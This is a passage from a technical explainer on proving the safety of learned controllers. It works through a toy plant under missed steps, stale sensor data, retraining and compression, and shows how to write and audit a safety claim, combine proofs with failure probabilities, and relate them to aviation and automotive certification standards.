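In the worked example, the next state is 1.2x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1, and the state must stay between −2 and 2. If x is just above 0.5, the policy outputs −1, and the state can fall to about −0.5. If the controller then misses a step, the action stays at −1 and the state can reach −1.7, which is still safe, and the controller can recover at the next step. If it misses a second step in a row, the state can reach −3.14, outside the safe range. The same calculation for the other cells shows that this controller tolerates any single missed step, but not two in a row.

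A graph-based proof of this requires each abstract state to record the cell, the action in force and whether the controller missed the last step, which raises the number of states from eight to as many as 48. If a step can be late by part of a period, the calculation must also cover every possible delay. The machine can enforce the limit with a watchdog timer, which switches to a fallback controller when an action does not arrive in time. The fallback must be safe from every state the plant could have reached by then.

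Old sensor data can be dangerous even if every action arrives on time. Suppose each reading after the first is one step old and the disturbance is always 0.1:

| Step | True state | Reading | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.51 | −0.51 | +1 | 0.488 |
| 1 | 0.488 | −0.51 | +1 | 1.686 |
| 2 | 1.686 | 0.488 | 0 | 2.123 |

The plant becomes unsafe after three steps, although the eight-cell proof is correct for current readings. To cover the delay, the model can store the previous state as an extra variable. A simpler method is to treat the delay as a sensor error of up to the reading's maximum age times the quantity's maximum rate of change. For a car closing on an obstacle at up to 10 metres per second, a distance reading that is 0.2 seconds old can be 2 metres too large. Timestamps let the controller reject readings older than the maximum age, but the proof must then cover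 what the controller does when it rejects one.

### Retraining and compression

Retraining changes the policy's actions, so the old proof does not automatically apply, but engineers may be able to reuse much of it. The plant still responds to each action in the same way, and the old invariant set still works if every new action keeps the plant inside it. In the worked example, any action between −3.7 and −0.5 does this when the state is in the cell from 1.5 to 2. A network verifier can test whether the new policy stays within each cell's limits without searching the graph again.

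If one cell fails this test, the new policy may still be safe, but proving it requires a new search. If the disturbance set came from recordings made under the old policy, engineers also have to check that it is still valid under the new one. A policy that keeps learning during operation would need these checks before every update. A run-time shield avoids repeated proofs about the policy.

Compression reduces a network's size by deleting weights or storing them with fewer digits. Engineers can verify the compressed network directly or bound how far its output can differ from the original's. Murray cites tools that calculate such a bound over a whole region of inputs, though the tools assume exact arithmetic for both networks.

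In the worked example, a change in the action has the same effect as a disturbance. The proof holds for disturbances up to 0.6 and the plant needs only 0.1 of that, so the action may change by up to 0.5 in any state. If compression moves the point at which the policy switches from 0 to −1, the action changes by 1 in some states, which exceeds this allowance but may still be harmless. For example, if the policy now outputs 0 up to x = 0.6, the next state from there is at most 0.82. In such cases, it is enough to check the affected cells.

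An update to a graphics driver or software library can change the order of addition even if the weights stay the same. A proof with a rounding margin that covers every order still applies if the precision and rounding rules have not changed. A proof that assumes one fixed order must be repeated for the new order, and a controller checked by exhaustive execution must be run on every input again.

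## Writing the safety claim and auditing it

A safety claim has to record what the proof covers, not only that the controller is "guaranteed safe", so that engineers can tell when the proof stops applying. For example, the proof may no longer apply if a software library changes, a sensor reading arrives late or a gust exceeds the limit.

### A form for the claim

The form below describes the worked example, xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + uₜ + wₜ. The policy outputs −1 when x is above 0.5, +1 when x is below −0.5, and 0 otherwise. The eight-cell proof holds for disturbances up to 0.6. To make the example more realistic, we assume the sensor can be wrong by up to 0.05.

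| Entry | Worked example |
|---|---|
| System version | The plant model above, with version 1.0 of the policy |
| Property | x stays between −2 and 2 at every step; the time between steps is not covered |
| Starting set | Every x from −2 to 2 |
| Operating domain | A current reading, wrong by at most 0.05, and a new action at every step |
| Disturbance set | Every w from −0.6 to 0.6, including wind, motor error and model error |
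| Time horizon | Unlimited |
| Computed exactly | The policy's action for every reading |
| Over-approximated | The position of x within its cell; near a switching point, both actions |
| Sampled | Nothing |
| Software trusted | None for the proof, which is short enough to check by hand; on the machine, the program that runs the policy |
| Assumptions monitored | Size of w, age of each reading, arrival of each action |
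| Action when one fails | A backup controller takes over at the next step |

The sensor error requires two extra calculations, because the original proof assumed exact readings. Near x = 0.5 the policy may now output either 0 or −1. The worst cases are the action 0 at x = 0.55 and the action −1 at x = 0.45:

1.2 × 0.55 + 0 + 0.6 = 1.26

1.2 × 0.45 − 1 − 0.6 = −1.06

Both results are well inside the safe range, and the same holds near −0.5 by symmetry, so the proof survives.

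The disturbance limit has no such slack, so every error that affects the next state must fit within the 0.6. For example, if the real plant multiplies x by 1.25 instead of 1.2, the error is 0.1 at x = 2, which leaves 0.5 for the wind.

The claim is "From every start between −2 and 2, version 1.0 of the policy keeps x between −2 and 2 at every step, for unlimited time, provided that w stays between −0.6 and 0.6, each reading is current and correct to within 0.05, and a new action arrives at every step." Dropping any of these conditions would make the claim false.

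### What one sampled entry does to the claim

Suppose the policy is a large network, and engineers run it at four points in each cell instead of bounding its output over the whole cell. The entry under "Sampled" then changes from "Nothing" to "The policy's actions". The faulty policy that steers the wrong way between 1.20 and 1.30 can pass this check, so engineers can no longer use the word "guaranteed" and can claim only that they found no path to failure in a graph built from the tested points. If they also run the closed loop from 3,000 random starts without a failure, they can add, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000 for starts and disturbances drawn in the same way.

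Sampling weakens a guarantee less when it supports an assumption than when it supports a step in the proof. Suppose the limit of 0.6 comes from 30,000 hours of recordings in which the disturbance w never exceeded it. The proof still covers every disturbance within the limit, so the claim can keep the wording "guaranteed while w stays within 0.6 of zero". The recordings are evidence about how often that condition fails.

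### Monitoring the assumptions

The machine can estimate each disturbance after the fact by subtracting 1.2 times the old reading and the action from the new reading. Since both readings may be wrong by 0.05, the estimate can be wrong by:

0.05 + 1.2 × 0.05 = 0.11

A monitor that fires at 0.6 would therefore miss some disturbances above the limit. To catch them all, it has to fire at 0.49. If ordinary disturbances stay below 0.1, their estimates never exceed 0.21, so the lower threshold causes no false alarms.

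Switching the controller off would be a poor response because, without control, a state of 1 grows to 2.07 in four steps, even in calm air. A backup controller with a stronger motor could instead apply −1.2 times the reading. This would cancel the plant's own motion, leaving the next state equal to the disturbance plus at most 0.06 of sensor error. The plant would then stay safe for disturbances of up to 1.94.

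The backup acts one step after the gust that triggered it, so the ordinary policy has to handle the first gust alone. From x = 2, a gust of 0.7 takes the plant to 2.1 in one step. But if the previous three disturbances were all below 0.1, x is within 0.76 of zero, and the plant stays safe under a sudden gust of up to 1.3. The last entry of the form should include this limit, because "the backup takes over" alone suggests that the monitor protects the plant from any gust.

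### Combining the proof with a probability

If the proof is valid, the plant can fail only when at least one assumption fails. The probability of failure over any period is therefore at most the probability that some assumption fails during it:

P(failure) ≤ P(assumption 1 fails) + P(assumption 2 fails) + …

The sum is valid even if the assumptions tend to fail together, as they might in a storm that brings strong gusts and blinds a sensor.

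By the rule of three, 30,000 hours of recordings without a disturbance above 0.6 support a rate of at most one such hour in 10,000, with 95 per cent confidence. Suppose also that the controller misses a deadline in at most one hour in 100,000, and that the other assumptions always hold. The total is then 1.1 hours in 10,000:

| Operation | Hours | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| One mission | 10 | 0.11 per cent chance of failure |
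| One machine for a year | 3,000 | 33 per cent chance of failure |
| 100 machines for a year | 300,000 | 33 hours with a broken assumption, on average |

These figures are upper bounds, and the real failure rate may be far lower because the plant often survives a broken assumption. Engineers need separate evidence to claim a lower rate. If they test the machine for 300 hours with gusts above the limit and it never fails, they can claim that at most 1 in 100 such hours leads to failure. Since such gusts occur in at most one hour in 10,000, this gives at most one gust-related failure in a million hours. The claim holds only if the test gusts resemble the real ones. Its confidence is also only about 90 per cent, because each of the two estimates has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong.

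The proof may also be wrong, for example because of a bug in the verifier. If engineers put the chance of this at 1 in 1,000, they should add 0.001 to the bound, which nearly doubles the bound for a ten-hour mission. Shorter missions don't reduce this term, and a flaw in the proof affects every machine in the fleet at once. Checking the proof with a second program can therefore be more useful than collecting more wind data.

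### An order of questions for an auditor

The questions below start with those an auditor can answer from the documents alone, and those that need the verifier's files come later. This order can save time because many weak claims fail the early questions.

| | Question | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which program does the proof cover? | The machine runs a different network file, number format or software library |
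| 2 | Does the property rule out the accident? | It concerns single decisions, or ignores the time between steps |
| 3 | Where can the controller take over? | Logs contain starts outside the starting set |
| 4 | What supports the disturbance limit? | It equals the most the proof can tolerate, and nobody can produce recordings or a physical reason |
| 5 | How long does the proof apply? | The claim gives no time horizon, or the search stopped early |
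| 6 | How did the tool find the actions and transitions? | It used test points or a learned model, with no proven bound on the states in between |
| 7 | How many cells are undecided? | The safe and unsafe cells don't add up to the total |
| 8 | Who has checked the result? | The second tool shares code with the first, or nobody saved the invariant set |
| 9 | What happens when an assumption fails? | Nobody has proved the fallback safe for the larger disturbance |

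The warning sign in row 4 applies to the disturbance limit in the worked example, because 0.6 is exactly where the proof stops working. The 30,000 hours of recordings resolve this concern only if engineers made them before knowing what limit the proof needed, or at least didn't discard any hours that conflicted with that limit.

A bad answer to an audit question can narrow a safety claim without invalidating it. For example, the restricted ACAS Xu proof covers the rounded controller and checks separation only once a second. The proof is correct, but it would be false to claim that it covers the original networks or every instant of the flight.

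An auditor can also test the verifier on a controller with a known fault, such as the policy that steers the wrong way between 1.20 and 1.30. The verifier is unsound if it reports that this controller is safe. Passing this test does not prove that it is sound, because it may still miss other faults.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) recommends a broader set of questions to regulators in Asia and the Pacific. None of them is about a proof, and some cover points that a mathematical audit can easily omit, such as what the system should not be used for and what documents and test evidence the authority needs to see.

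### Formal methods under DO-333

Aviation certification already accepts proofs about conventional software. DO-178C is the main standard for airborne software, and DO-333, its 2011 supplement on formal methods, allows but does not require developers to replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. The analysis must be sound, the developer must justify its assumptions, and some tests on the aircraft's own computer are still necessary.

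A trained network fits poorly into this system because DO-178C calls for developers to trace each part of the code to a written requirement, and nobody can do this for individual weights. Standard test coverage measures also lose their meaning. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can reach 100 per cent coverage, since every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. DO-333 is therefore easier to apply to a conventional run-time shield than to the trained policy.

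### The European and US positions

Aviation standards assign software a design assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues (2025), EASA would at first accept machine learning only at level C or lower, and only if the network learned offline from labelled examples. A flight controller trained by reinforcement learning would not meet the training requirement, and it would often be at level A or B.

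EASA has since started to extend its framework. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI in aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* explains that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and that reinforcement learning will follow later. Public comments closed in March 2026, but *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had yet to respond to them. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

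The draft third issue of EASA's concept paper on AI, released for comment in June 2026, includes reinforcement learning and considers systems that operate with no human present. The draft is non-binding guidance. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about its opening chapters, describes the aim as bounded and managed uncertainty, on the grounds that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning system. This view is realistic for a large network that processes camera images, but too pessimistic for small closed loops, since the proofs for Horizontal CAS and the repaired cruise controllers cover every behaviour of their models.

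EASA does recognise a use for proofs. Its 2023 report with the avionics company Collins Aerospace, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, concluded that formal methods can help show that a network is stable, robust and behaves as intended. The test case was a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance crews on the ground, so it involved no closed loop. The report also found that the tools need to scale better.

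The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies more on individual projects. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* acknowledges that the industry "lacks a method for the safety assurance of AI". It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes in operation, and recommends starting with low-risk uses. A proof about a finished policy could apply only to learned AI.

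The FAA also wants evidence about the finished network, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report the agency's concern that the planned industry standard focuses on the development process instead. The FAA expects developers to specify and demonstrate characteristics that include the network's expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, and how much the output changes when the input changes. A network verifier can bound that change in output over a whole region of inputs. A low expected error, like a high average reward, cannot rule out a rare failure.

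FAA-sponsored research has considered level A as well. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, built safety arguments for a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and conventional software does the steering. Their approach has to establish three properties:

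- **Intent:** the specified behaviour is what people need.
- **Correctness:** the system behaves as specified in the foreseeable conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything the system does beyond the specification is harmless.

A closed-loop proof would be strong evidence of correctness for the modelled system, but it would add little evidence of intent, because the verifier does not check the unsafe set it is given. The report is not FAA policy, and its arguments are for networks trained by supervised learning.

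### The standard for learned components

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing the first aviation standard for machine-learning components, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Their August 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), limit the first issue to supervised learning that stops before deployment, at level C or below, and defer reinforcement learning to the second issue.

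The slides also describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A developer could still submit a deterministic guarantee as additional evidence, but the standard's own measure of safety is statistical.

The committee was aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, after its first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. That date has passed, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A separate analysis of what reinforcement learning would need is due in June 2027.

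### Road vehicles

The standards for cars are broader in scope but no stricter about proof. ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronic systems, recommends but does not require formal verification of software units at its two highest integrity levels. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera failing to detect a pedestrian in low sun, and requires developers to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI components. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for each step.

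None of these aviation or automotive documents requires a deterministic proof of a learned component, but a proof can support an argument in a safety case. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) presents an iterative process for building such arguments for reinforcement learning. Its example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding. The completed claim form would fit into such a safety case, with separate evidence for each assumption.

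### A network the FAA accepted

The best-documented approval is for a small neural network that advises pilots rather than controlling the aircraft. Collins Aerospace developed it to suggest the best cruising altitude, which the pilot can accept or reject. It replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, report that the company deliberately chose a function at level D, where a failure has only minor consequences.

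The company gave the FAA a description of the network and the conditions in which it should operate, a record of the training data and process, and test results for accuracy and reliability. They then agreed on how this evidence could meet the existing rules and recorded the agreement in an approved "issue paper", which the FAA uses for novel cases. Being only one part of a larger system did not reduce the assurance required of the network.

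This is a precedent for certifying a fixed network based on tests, at a level where mistakes do little harm. It would not apply to a network that steers the aircraft, because the record of successful tests would have to be impossibly long.

The table underlying ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu, came from dynamic programming rather than a trained network. This makes ACAS X a weaker precedent than the FAA's roadmap may suggest by describing its risk models as the product of machine learning.

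In 2023, learned controllers flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, in mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot for DARPA, the US defence research agency. Safety pilots on board the X-62A could switch the learned controllers off at any time. The pilots served as the fallback controller, so the flights could go ahead without a proof that the learned controllers were safe.
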